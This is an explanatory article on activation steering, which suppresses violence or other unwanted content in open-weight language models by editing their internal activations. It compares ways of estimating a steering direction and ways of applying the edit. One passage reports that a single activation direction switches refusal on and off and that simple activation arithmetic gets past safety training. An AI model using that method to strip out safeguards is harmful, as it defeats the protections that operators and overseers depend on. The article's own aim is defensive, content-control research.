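# Suppressing unwanted content in open-weight language models by steering their activations at inference time

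## How activation steering works and who can use it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the model's weights (its stored parameters) and the prompt unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more cheerful, more or less inclined to flatter, and, in one early demonstration, fixated on weddings. It can also suppress violence, sexual material or hate speech by pushing the activations away from that content at each step as the model writes. Steering requires access to the activations, so it is used mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

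### From prompt to next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The cat", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of "cat" becoming token 1777. The model looks up that number in a table to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in many early steering experiments, the vector has 1,600 entries.

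The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in the Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received and passes on the sum:

h′ = h + f(h)

Here h is the vector for one token entering the layer, f(h) is what the layer computes from h and the earlier tokens, and h′ is what the next layer receives. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Attention carries context forward, so the activation at the last token of a prompt holds information about everything before it. The experiments in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) therefore read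 the activation at that position.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer therefore takes several hundred passes through the model, and users can steer the activations during any of them.

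### Where the code goes

PyTorch, the library that most open-weight models run on, lets a programmer attach a small function to any layer, a hook, which fires whenever data passes through. For a Llama model the whole intervention can look like this:

```python
def steer(layer, args):
    return (args[0] - c * v,) + args[1:]

handle = model.model.layers[14].register_forward_pre_hook(steer)
```

`args[0]` is the residual stream about to enter layer 14. `v` is the steering direction, a vector of the same length computed beforehand by comparing activations on contrasting examples, and `c` is the steering strength. A hook that saves a copy of `args[0]` and returns nothing would read the activations without changing the output. Calling `handle.remove()` restores the original model.

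Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) worked in much this way in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using PyTorch and the Hugging Face Transformers library. Operators serving a model to many people at once now have a more convenient tool. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that edits the hidden states of chosen layers during generation in vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The operator sets the direction, layers and strength in a configuration file, and can override all of them for a single request.

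The snippet makes two important choices that are easy to overlook, which layer to steer and which tokens to edit. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. Early layers mostly handle grammar and local word sense, while more abstract content forms in later layers. In that model, activations for refusing and complying answers separated quite suddenly at layer 10. The snippet edits all tokens, including the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues edited only the tokens after the user's prompt. Steering is usually applied to the residual stream, but it can be applied elsewhere. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a method for steering by category of harm, intervenes on the attention part of the layer.

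### The assumption behind the subtraction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why adding numbers to a model's activations need not produce rubbish, as adding them to a loosely chosen region of a running program's memory normally would. The hypothesis, as worded in a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, is that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to that paper. A feature is any property of the text that one might want to measure or change, such as its sentiment, language or level of violence.

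The older and simpler case is word vectors. Take the vector for "king", add the difference between "woman" and "man", and the result lies close to "queen". If something similar holds inside a language model, then any activation z splits into two parts,

z = z⊥ + αf

where f is a direction of length one for the feature, α is the amount of the feature present, and z⊥ is everything at right angles to f. Subtracting cf changes α to α − c and leaves z⊥ exactly as it was. This is the whole appeal of the method for suppression: less violence, with the topic, the grammar and the facts intact. The guarantee covers only that one layer, however. The layers above it are not linear, and what they make of the edited vector is a matter for experiment.

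The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Steering requires only the weak version, and only for the content being steered. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, base their case for steering on a still looser claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice.

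Lee and colleagues are more wary of the weak version because almost no result could refute it. They argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the test data. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but the same kind of readout was 99 per cent accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. "Violence" may well correspond less closely to a feature the model uses than the person steering supposes. Experiments that test the linear picture, including some that contradict it, are discussed later with the side effects of steering.

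### Who holds the control

Only whoever runs a model can steer it. Turner and colleagues note that their method does not work through an ordinary API, the interface through which a company rents out a model, because the provider would have to record and expose the activations and generally does not. A company can steer its own closed model. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it until the model's answers drifted towards the bridge, but Anthropic's customers could not adjust the feature themselves.

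Whoever runs an open-weight model controls how it is steered. Someone running one on a home computer sets limits only for themselves, while a firm that runs the model for others decides whether its users have any control over the steering.

The same access also lets people bypass a model's safeguards. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single vector in the residual stream switches refusal on and off in chat models, and *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) concludes that simple arithmetic on the residual stream is enough to get past safety training. A steering hook therefore cannot stop someone who controls the machine, because they can delete it. It can still restrict people who only send prompts to someone else's machine, and it suits people who control the machine but want the limit.

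### Prompts, fine-tuning and filters

The simplest alternative to steering is to add an instruction, such as to avoid gore, to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. This requires no access to the weights, but prompts are uneven in their effect and hard to adjust by degrees, whereas the steering strength c can take any value. Panickssery and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, using 50 multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. They scored each behaviour by the average probability the model gave to the answer showing it. Subtracting the steering direction lowered the score more than a system prompt against the behaviour did in five of the seven cases, and the prompt lowered it more in the other two, though the differences were often only a few hundredths. The gap was widest for refusal, where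 the score fell from 0.78 to 0.74 with the prompt, 0.56 with steering and 0.41 with both. None of the seven behaviours is a content category like violence or sexual material, so the results are at best suggestive for content suppression, but they do give a reason to try the two methods together.

Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples, changes the weights themselves. It is more flexible than steering, which Turner and colleagues doubt could ever teach a model a new skill, but suppression doesn't require one. At small scale, fine-tuning takes little computation, which weakens the usual objection that it is expensive. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on a thousand examples, and under five minutes on one to compute a steering direction. The difference grows when the rules keep changing. Ghosh and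 colleagues point to safety policies that a deployer revises repeatedly, with each revision requiring another round of training. Setting separate limits for each user would also require separate training runs, whereas steering needs only a different vector and multiplier.

Ostermann and colleagues rate these methods on eight criteria. Steering directions computed from differences between examples score well because they need little data and computing, leave unrelated behaviour alone, and are easy to reverse, whereas fine-tuning scores badly on reversibility. They also score well on reliability, but that rating is harder to accept. Braun's thesis builds on earlier findings that the same steering direction can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

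A filter is typically a second model that reads the finished text and classifies it, such as Llama Guard 2, which *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses to judge completions in its experiments. Filters have the advantage of examining the words the user would see, and they also work on closed models. But a classifier can only pass or reject a text, so if one paragraph of an answer is bad, the user either loses the whole answer or gets the bad paragraph, unless another system rewrites it. Steering tries to make the model write a different paragraph in the first place but doesn't check whether it did, so a careful deployer might well want to use a filter as well.

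### Harmful content and merely unwanted content

People suppress content for two different reasons. One is that nearly everyone considers the content harmful, such as help with planning a violent crime. In these cases the request is usually harmful too, the person making it may be trying to get around the safeguards, and a flat refusal is a good outcome.

The other reason is personal. Suppose a reader who finds graphic violence distressing asks a model to describe some historical revolutions. The question is innocent and the answer is lawful, but the answer may describe the guillotine and massacres in more detail than this reader can stand. PaperNotes uses this question, in its summary of a paper on personalized safety control, to show that ordinary safety training misses such cases because it assumes that harmful outputs come from harmful inputs. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control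 via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention*, the paper it summarizes, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. It treats safety preferences as subjective and aims to suppress what a particular user does not want.

The reader wants to learn about revolutions without the gore, so refusing to answer would fail them. A single setting for everyone would not work either, because somebody else, perhaps a historian, may need the detail that this reader wants removed. The technical problem is easier in one respect, since this reader wants the safeguard to work and will not look for a prompt that defeats it.

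Some cases fall in between. Ghosh and colleagues describe a character in a crime game who has to be able to talk about crime. A general-purpose moderation system would block much of the plot, but the studio wants to rule out only certain categories of content.

### From Activation Addition to selective steering

Researchers were moving models' internal states along meaningful directions before today's language models existed. In the 2010s, they could add a smile to a generated face by shifting the image generator's internal variables, and in 2017 Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text model that set the sentiment of its output. By 2022 Subramani and colleagues were extracting steering vectors from a language model, but each vector required a separate optimization run.

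Turner and colleagues removed that step in 2023. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt. Adding a direction for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. The effect on toxic text was much smaller. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for the OPT model and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3, and both models became less fluent. A later version of the paper omits an early claim that the method beat all others at detoxification.

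Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition as a preprint in December 2023 and at the ACL conference in August 2024. Their method used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one and averaged the activation differences to reduce noise. By October 2024, *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* had computed separate directions for categories such as adult content and hate speech.

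All of these methods apply their edit to every prompt, even those that don't call for it. Work on steering in 2025 and 2026 focused mainly on the drawbacks of this. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, observe that steering every prompt often makes a model refuse harmless questions. Newer methods try to intervene selectively. *Guiding Giants* (2025) adds a small controller network that sets the strength for each input and divides it among the layers. The personalized method from ICLR 2026 stays inactive unless the prompt's activation is unusually close to the activations of the unwanted content.

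## Finding the direction of unwanted content from contrasting examples

To subtract violence from a model's activations, a developer first needs a direction for violence, which is a list of several thousand numbers that nobody could write by hand. Developers usually find it by running the model on texts with and without violence, saving the activations at one layer, and subtracting the non-violent group's activations from the violent group's. The result includes everything that differs between the two groups, and violence may be a small part of it. If most of the violent texts are about war and most of the peaceful ones are about cooking, the result is largely a direction for war.

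*Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* (ICLR 2026), a paper on suppressing content that a particular user dislikes, compares three ways of doing the subtraction. In the paper, "harmful" means anything the user wants to avoid, including lawful content that is merely unwelcome.

- Instance-Level Contrast Shift (ILCS) takes one harmful and one harmless text on the same topic and subtracts the harmless activation from the harmful one. It follows Activation Addition, which subtracted "Hate" from "Love".
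- Unpaired Mean Shift (UMS) averages the activations over a set of harmful texts and subtracts the average over a set of harmless ones, without matching their topics. It follows the work of Arditi and colleagues on the refusal direction.
- Paired Contrast Mean Shift (PCMS), the paper's own method, matches each harmful text with a harmless text on the same topic, subtracts within each pair, and averages the differences.

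The argument for PCMS is based on a small statistical model and a test on three language models. Both the statistical model and the test scores are taken from PaperNotes's summary of the ICLR paper.

### Topic, harm and noise

The statistical model treats an activation X as a sum:

X = τ(Z) + hₖ(Z) + ε

Z is the topic of the text, and τ(Z) is what the topic contributes to the activation. The label k is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and hₖ(Z) is what the harm or its absence contributes. The noise ε covers what is specific to the individual text, such as its wording, and has mean zero.

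For topic Z, the difference due to harm is a(Z) = h₁(Z) − h₀(Z). The model may represent violence somewhat differently in a text about war than in a text about football, so a(Z) can vary with the topic. All three methods estimate its average over topics, a*.

In ILCS both texts have the same topic, Z′, so τ(Z′) appears in both activations and cancels:

X₁ − X₀ = a(Z′) + ε₁ − ε₀

The difference between the two texts' activations contains the noise of both. If each text's noise has variance s², summed over all the entries of the vector, and the two texts' noise is independent, the difference has a noise variance of 2s². The vector also depends on the pair's topic, since a(Z′) is not a*. Writing more pairs about football would reduce the noise but would not reduce the gap between football violence and violence in general.

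UMS reduces the noise by averaging, to 2s²/n with n texts in each set. But the topics of the two sets differ, so the topic parts no longer cancel. To keep the formula short, suppose that harm makes the same difference on every topic. As n grows, the UMS vector then settles on

a* + b, with b = (average τ in the harmful set) − (average τ in the harmless set)

The error b, which statisticians call bias, does not depend on n, the number of texts. A developer who collects ten times as many texts from the same two sources therefore gets a more precise estimate of the wrong vector. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and more data reduces only the variance.

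PCMS averages n pair differences:

(1/n) Σ (X₁,ᵢ − X₀,ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ a(Zᵢ) + averaged noise

As in ILCS, which is PCMS with n = 1, the topic part cancels within each pair, so the expected value of the PCMS estimate is a*, provided the topics of the pairs are a fair sample of the topics that matter. The variance is (v + 2s²)/n, where n is the number of pairs and v measures how much a(Z) varies between topics.

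| Estimator | Data | Error left with unlimited data of the same kind | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILCS | one pair, one topic | a(Z′) − a* | 2s² |
| UMS | two unmatched sets of n texts | topic bias b | shrinks as 1/n |
| PCMS | n pairs, each matched by topic | none, if the model holds | (v + 2s²)/n |

The proviso in the last row matters because pairing cancels only what the two texts share. If the harmful text in each pair is also longer, angrier or worse spelled, that difference becomes part of h, and PCMS averages it into the direction.

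### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation had only two entries, one for topic and one for harm. The topic entry is 4 for texts about war and 0 for texts about cooking, and the harm entry is 1 for violent texts and 0 for others. Texts about war make up 80 per cent of the harmful set and 20 per cent of the harmless set.

The average harmful text is then at (3.2, 1) and the average harmless text at (0.8, 0), so the unpaired difference is (2.4, 1). Its length is √(2.4² + 1²) = 2.6, and its cosine with the true harm direction (0, 1) is 1/2.6, or about 0.385. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With matched pairs, the difference is (4, 1) − (4, 0) = (0, 1) for war and (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (0, 1) for cooking, so the average paired difference is (0, 1) whatever the mix of topics.

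Subtracting the unpaired difference once from a violent war text, at (4, 1), moves it to (1.6, 0), which removes all of the violence but also more than half of the war content. A violent cooking text, at (0, 1), moves to (−2.4, 0), which corresponds to no text. Many implementations first scale the direction to length one, so subtracting it once removes 0.923 from the topic coordinate and only 0.385 from the harm coordinate. A developer who increases the strength to remove the remaining harm also removes more of the topic.

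The unpaired difference would also be (0, 1) if both sets were half war and half cooking. In practice, however, someone would have to balance the sets on every property that might matter, and random sampling from an even mix leaves some imbalance. With 100 texts drawn at random for each set, the topic entry of the difference would typically be off by about 0.28. Matched pairs avoid this error because each war text is compared with another war text.

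This example has no noise, so one pair works as well as a thousand, which makes ILCS look better than it is. If each activation entry had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the entries of a single pair's difference would be off by about 1.4, more than the harm signal itself. Averaging 100 pairs would reduce this error to 0.14. Real activations have thousands of entries, each adding its own error, so a direction taken from a single pair can be mostly noise even when no single entry has a large error.

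### The worst-case argument

A perfect estimate of a* may still not be the best vector to subtract, because nobody knows exactly how the layers above the edit measure violence in the activation. The ICLR paper assumes that they use a linear score w·x, where x is the activation and w is an unknown list of weights, and that this score correlates positively with harm, so that w·a* > 0. Its Proposition 1 states that, among directions of length one, subtracting a*/‖a*‖ gives the largest worst-case reduction in the score over all such w.

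The two-dimensional example shows why. The score given by w = (−5, 1) rises with harm but falls steeply with war, and it meets the condition because w·(0, 1) = 1. Subtracting one unit of (0, 1) lowers this score by 1, but subtracting one unit of the unpaired direction, (0.923, 0.385), raises it by about 4.2. Any direction other than a* has a component at right angles to a*, so there is always a permitted w for which subtracting that direction raises the score.

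EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had already published a similar proof for the ordinary difference in means, δ, with an assumption that is easier to picture. It assumes that the best linear predictor of the concept as the model represents it also predicts the labels better than a constant guess would, even if the concept and the labels don't match exactly. (The loss that scores the predictions must be convex and must never decrease when a prediction moves towards the wrong label.) Suppose a predictor's average output were no higher on texts labelled harmful than on the rest. By convexity, replacing each group's outputs with their average cannot increase the loss, and since those averages are in the wrong order, a single constant would do at least as well. So any linear predictor that beats a constant must have a higher average output on the harmful texts, which means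 its weight vector has a positive inner product with δ. The argument about right angles then completes the proof.

This assumption allows for mislabelled examples and for only partial overlap between the model's representation of violence and the labeller's definition, which we should expect given the Othello experiment. But the guarantee is weak. It fixes the sign of the effect but not a minimum size, because w·a* can be arbitrarily close to zero. It applies to adding a fixed vector and reading the result linearly, whereas real layers are nonlinear. It also does not cover damage to the rest of the answer, which matters to users too.

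The proof gives no reason to prefer paired examples, either. On the sets in which 80 and 20 per cent of the texts are about war, a predictor that uses only the topic beats a constant guess, so it remains a candidate for the model's notion of harm. The direction that best guards against all the candidates is then (2.4, 1). On matched data, the same predictor does no better than chance and is ruled out. The theorem gives the safest direction for a given dataset, but whether that direction is about violence depends on how the texts were collected.

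### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

The ICLR paper tested the estimators on innocent questions like the one about historical revolutions. Its authors built a set of such questions as a stress test, covering violence, politics, sexuality and mental health. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the answers for utility from 1 to 10 and for harmfulness from 1 to 5. These are the averages over the four categories for Llama-3.1-8B, as PaperNotes reports them, with the least harmful answers first:

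| Method | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UMS | 1.43 | 5.80 |
| PCMS | 1.73 | 7.95 |
| ILCS-local | 2.51 | 7.57 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 2.82 | 8.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 2.86 | 8.09 |
| ILCS-global | 2.95 | 6.23 |
| No steering | 3.36 | 8.51 |

PCMS reduced harmfulness by 1.63 points and utility by 0.56. Putting examples in the prompt reduced utility nearly as much, by 0.42, but reduced harmfulness by only 0.50. Both versions of ILCS did worse than PCMS on both measures. The two versions presumably differ in whether the single pair comes from the topic of the question or is used for every question. If so, their scores fit the theory, since a pair from the wrong topic should do worse.

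The UMS result is harder to interpret. UMS had the lowest harmfulness of all, but its utility fell by 2.71 points. This roughly matches the two-dimensional example, in which removing the harm also removes much of the topic. Part of the result could also come from the size of the push. PaperNotes gives the edit as X − αd, where d is the plain average difference and α the strength. A UMS vector includes the topic bias, so it may well be longer than the PCMS vector and push harder at the same α. A strong push in almost any direction spoils an answer, and spoiled answers are seldom graphic. Varying α for both methods and comparing their utility at equal harmfulness would separate the quality of the direction from the size of the push.

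PaperNotes also reports that PCMS is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beats it on both measures. This is true of the averages, but it is also true of UMS, retrieval, and doing nothing. Comparing PCMS with retrieval is more informative. PCMS scores 0.20 lower on utility and 1.09 lower on harmfulness, a loss of utility that most users who had asked for less violence would accept.

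The pattern held on other models. For political content on Mistral-7B, PCMS lowered harmfulness from 4.05 to 1.88 and utility from 8.77 to 7.94. For violence on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, harmfulness fell from 2.87 to 1.62 and utility from 9.05 to 8.56. GPT-4o both sorted the texts by topic and scored the answers, so an unusual standard for what counts as violence could have affected both steps. The authors repeated the scoring with Claude 3.7 and reached the same conclusions, and human raters put harmfulness at 1.79 with PCMS and 3.52 without it.

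### What a lopsided topic does to a direction

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested topic bias more directly by introducing it on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example texts into five topic groups. For each concept they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group. They computed steering directions from both sets and scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

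With the lopsided set, the score fell 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. The direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the overrepresented topic, so most of what the researchers were adding to the model was topic. When they used their knowledge of the planted topic to remove that part from the direction, the score rose to 0.583. This is clear evidence, because the two sets differed only in their mix of topics. However, the experiment used a variant that subtracts the average of all the concepts' means, whereas UMS subtracts the mean of one harmless set. The task was also to make the model express a concept, not suppress one as UMS does.

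Matched pairs also reduce the amount of data needed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the effects of two training datasets on a model across a set of test items. The difference was 0.502 standard deviations when the measurements were analysed as pairs, but 0.0803 when the same measurements were treated as two independent samples, because variation in the items' difficulty and length obscured it. The measurements concerned training gradients, so the ratio won't carry over to steering directions, but subtracting within pairs cancels shared variation in the same way.

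However, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, for refusal directions in a single model architecture, topic-matched contrasts gave purer directions that had hardly any effect, while unmatched contrasts gave contaminated directions that worked. A developer with a clean set of pairs therefore still needs to check that the resulting direction has an effect.

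### Writing the pairs

The strictest pairs differ by one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 100 subjects per concept and put each into a template with one of two endings, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Everything before the last word is identical, so the effects of subject, grammar and length cancel out. But these sentences are less realistic, and an activation read at the last word will partly reflect the word "sad" itself. This matters for suppressing content such as gore, because users who dislike gore mainly object to what is described rather than to the word.

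Looser pairs are closer to what a model writes. PCMS attaches harmful and harmless endings to texts on the same topic. A war pair might continue an account of a siege with the killing of prisoners in one version and the terms of the surrender in the other. Looser pairs also leave more room for accidental differences, which the person writing them may not notice because they come naturally. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* has a good example from image generation.

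In that 2026 paper, one set of prompts for age paired "a young woman" with "an old man", so the resulting direction changed people's sex along with their age. The remedy was to have a language model write a balanced set of pairs. Most developers now use a language model to write their pairs, but they still have to read the results.

Labels can cause the same problem as topics. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The contrasting examples differed systematically in the correct answer, so the difference vector mostly captured a preference for one answer over the other. In content suppression, the equivalent mistake would be to contrast violent texts that all end in a warning with peaceful texts that don't.

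In chat models, a contrast between harmful and harmless requests can easily pick up the refusal direction along with the content, because the activations probably reflect an upcoming refusal for many of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Contrasting passages of text, as PCMS does with its endings, at least moves the comparison towards what the user will read.

### Choosing the token, the layer and the number of pairs

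Each text produces an activation for every token at every layer, and the developer has to reduce these to one vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, while Xenos and colleagues average over all the prompt's tokens. The average is less sensitive to how a text ends, but it dilutes a difference that occupies only a few words. The last token is the natural choice for one-word pairs, but I expect the average to be safer for pairs that diverge for a whole paragraph.

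Most published work uses a layer in the middle of the model or slightly later. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. PCMS also edits a hand-picked middle layer. A developer can compute directions at every layer in one pass over the examples, then keep the one that works best on a separate set of prompts.

The number of pairs needed follows from the variance formula. Let r be the variance of a single pair difference divided by the squared length of a*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the noise is at right angles to a*, so the cosine between the PCMS estimate and a* is roughly 1/√(1 + r/n), where n is the number of pairs. If r were 20, the cosine would be 0.22 with one pair, 0.85 with 50, and 0.95 with 200. The returns diminish quickly, which is probably why so many experiments stop at a few dozen or a few hundred pairs.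 *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used about 50 for each behaviour.

Both sides of the contrast need enough examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a formula for the direction's variance when the concept examples are fixed and only the comparison examples grow in number. The variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparison examples, the same rate as for directions from trained classifiers. But with 20 violent texts and 10,000 peaceful ones, only the peaceful average is free of noise, and the peculiarities of the 20 violent texts stay in the direction.

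A simple check is to split the pairs in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. A low cosine means that there are too few pairs. A high cosine doesn't show that the direction is correct, because both halves can share the same bias, as they would if the war-heavy data were split.

A better check compares the direction with control directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured how far contrastive directions moved a behaviour the intended way on new prompts, and found an average gain of 0.124. Three controls produced almost no gain: random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random directions scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the contrastive directions did. The last control would help interpret the UMS result above, since it separates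 the effect of the particular direction from the effect of steering strongly in any direction. These tests are valid only if the examples used to set the direction, tune the strength and measure the outcome do not overlap, a rule that *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) applies throughout.

### Probes and principal components

Instead of averaging, a developer can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the text is harmful. The probe learns a weight for each entry in the activation, and these weights together form a direction. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, lightweight probes on intermediate layers separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99 per cent accuracy before the model had written anything.

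A direction that is good for detecting harmful content can be a poor one for steering. Suppose one entry of the activation holds harm plus random noise, and another holds the same noise alone. A probe detects harm best by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference in means between harmful and harmless examples is (1, 0), because the noise is on average the same in both groups. Steering along the probe's direction would change the second entry, which is unrelated to harm, and leave the two entries in a combination the model never produces by itself.

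One advantage of probes is that they can partly correct for unmatched data. In the war-heavy sets, topic varies a lot within each set, since one violent text in five is about cooking, while harm doesn't vary within a set. Topic is therefore the less reliable sign, and a probe gives it less weight. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in each entry, linear discriminant analysis, a classical kind of probe, would give a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.98, compared with 0.385 for the plain difference.

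Xenos and colleagues use the same information but still start from the difference in means. Their method finds the directions along which activations vary widely for the target concept but not for other concepts, and keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. In the test with the planted topic, the method kept 88 per cent of its score, and the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with that topic. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference in means, though a short instruction in the prompt scored 1.03. The method needs labelled examples of several other concepts, which a deployer suppressing several content categories will already have.

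Another common choice is the leading principal component of the pair differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* notes that people often call this a difference of means too, although it isn't one. The principal component doesn't protect against confounds, and in the sentence-pair task it had the same fault as the average. With Gemma-2-9B, a closely related method scored slightly below the plain difference of means on all four benchmarks that Xenos and colleagues used.

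### Concept vectors and single-example vectors

The concept vectors published in *Science* in 2026 come from a Recursive Feature Machine, which can learn a boundary that isn't flat. It starts by fitting a kernel machine, a flexible predictor that judges a new activation by its distance from the labelled ones. Next it calculates, at each example, how the prediction f would change if the activation moved a little in each direction. It collects these gradients in a matrix:

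M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Directions that strongly affect the prediction have large values in M. The procedure stretches the space along those directions, refits the predictor, and repeats this several times. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive.

This should help when harmful and harmless activations don't separate neatly along the line between their averages. It takes more computation, though, and has the same weakness as the probe, because M records whatever predicts the label. If every violent example is about war, refitting can't separate violence from war.

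A developer with very few examples can optimise a vector directly. They choose one prompt and one target text, such as an account of a battle without the gore, and keep the model's weights fixed. They add a small random vector at one layer, measure the probability the model assigns to the target text, and use the gradient to adjust the vector to raise that probability. Repeating this many times, with a limit on the vector's length, produces a steering direction. The same method can instead make a violent continuation less probable.

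A vector optimised to make one particular text more probable comes with evidence that it affects the output in at least one case, whereas an average difference may have no effect. It can also work on other prompts. But many vectors would make that text more probable, and some do so by favouring its vocabulary or opening words. With a single example, there is no averaging to remove these accidental effects, so the developer has to write other prompts and test the vector on them to find such effects.

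## Subtraction, projection, capping and refusal as ways to change the activations

A developer who has a direction for violence can use it to change the activations in several ways. The code shown earlier subtracts a fixed amount of the direction from every activation, whether or not the text is violent. Other edits remove whatever amount is present, remove only the excess over a limit, or rotate the activation without changing its length. A developer can also leave the violence direction alone and steer the model towards declining the request, so that the reader gets a refusal instead of a less violent answer.

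### Four edits on the same two activations

Let h be the activation of one token at one layer and v the steering direction, scaled to length one. The product h·v is then the amount of the unwanted content in h, which we can call its content score. Three of the edits differ only in how much of v they take away:

- Subtraction: h′ = h − cv, with the same strength c for every input.
- Projection: h′ = h − (h·v)v, which always brings the content score to zero.
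- Capping: h′ = h − max(h·v − m, 0)v, which lowers a score above the limit m to m and leaves other scores alone.

Rotation needs another direction b at right angles to v. If h has the amount p along b and q along v, turning it by an angle θ gives

p′ = p cos θ + q sin θ and q′ = q cos θ − p sin θ

and everything outside the plane of b and v stays as it was.

Suppose activations have only two entries and v is (0, 1), so the second entry measures violence. A violent passage gives the activation (2, 3), and a harmless one, such as one about the treaty that ended a war, gives (2, 0.2).

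| Edit | Unwanted (2, 3) becomes | Harmless (2, 0.2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, c = 2 | (2, 1) | (2, −1.8) |
| Projection | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cap, m = 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0.2) |
| Rotation, θ = 30° | (3.23, 1.60) | (1.83, −0.83) |

Subtraction and the cap have the same effect on the violent passage. The cap leaves the harmless passage unchanged, but subtraction moves its score to −1.8, far below that of an ordinary peaceful text. Later layers may never have received such a value in training, so it is hard to predict how they will respond to it. The model might produce an oddly bland account of the treaty or, at high strengths, broken sentences.

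Subtraction also lowers the scores of the worst passages too little. A score of 6 falls only to 4. Lowering it to 1 would take a strength of 5, which would also lower the harmless passage's score to −4.8. A developer who uses the same strength on every input has to choose between undercorrecting the worst passages and overcorrecting harmless ones.

Projection has no strength setting to tune, and in this example it barely changes the harmless passage. But a score of zero need not mean "no violence". If harmless texts averaged 5 along v and violent ones 8, projection would push both far below anything the model normally produces. A developer can avoid this by setting the score to the harmless average instead of zero. Every passage would still end up with the same score, though a history of a siege would normally contain more violence than a poem about a garden.

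With a cap, the reader sees the model's usual answer until the content passes the limit, and then a milder passage if the edit works as intended. A cap therefore suits someone who can tolerate a mention of the guillotine but not a close description. But it depends on a good direction. With the war-heavy direction from the previous section, a peaceful text about war would score high, and the cap would lower that score.

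Rotation by a fixed angle removes an amount that depends on p, which may have nothing to do with violence. A harmless activation at (10, 0.2) would end up with a content score of −4.83, a much larger error than subtraction would cause.

### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

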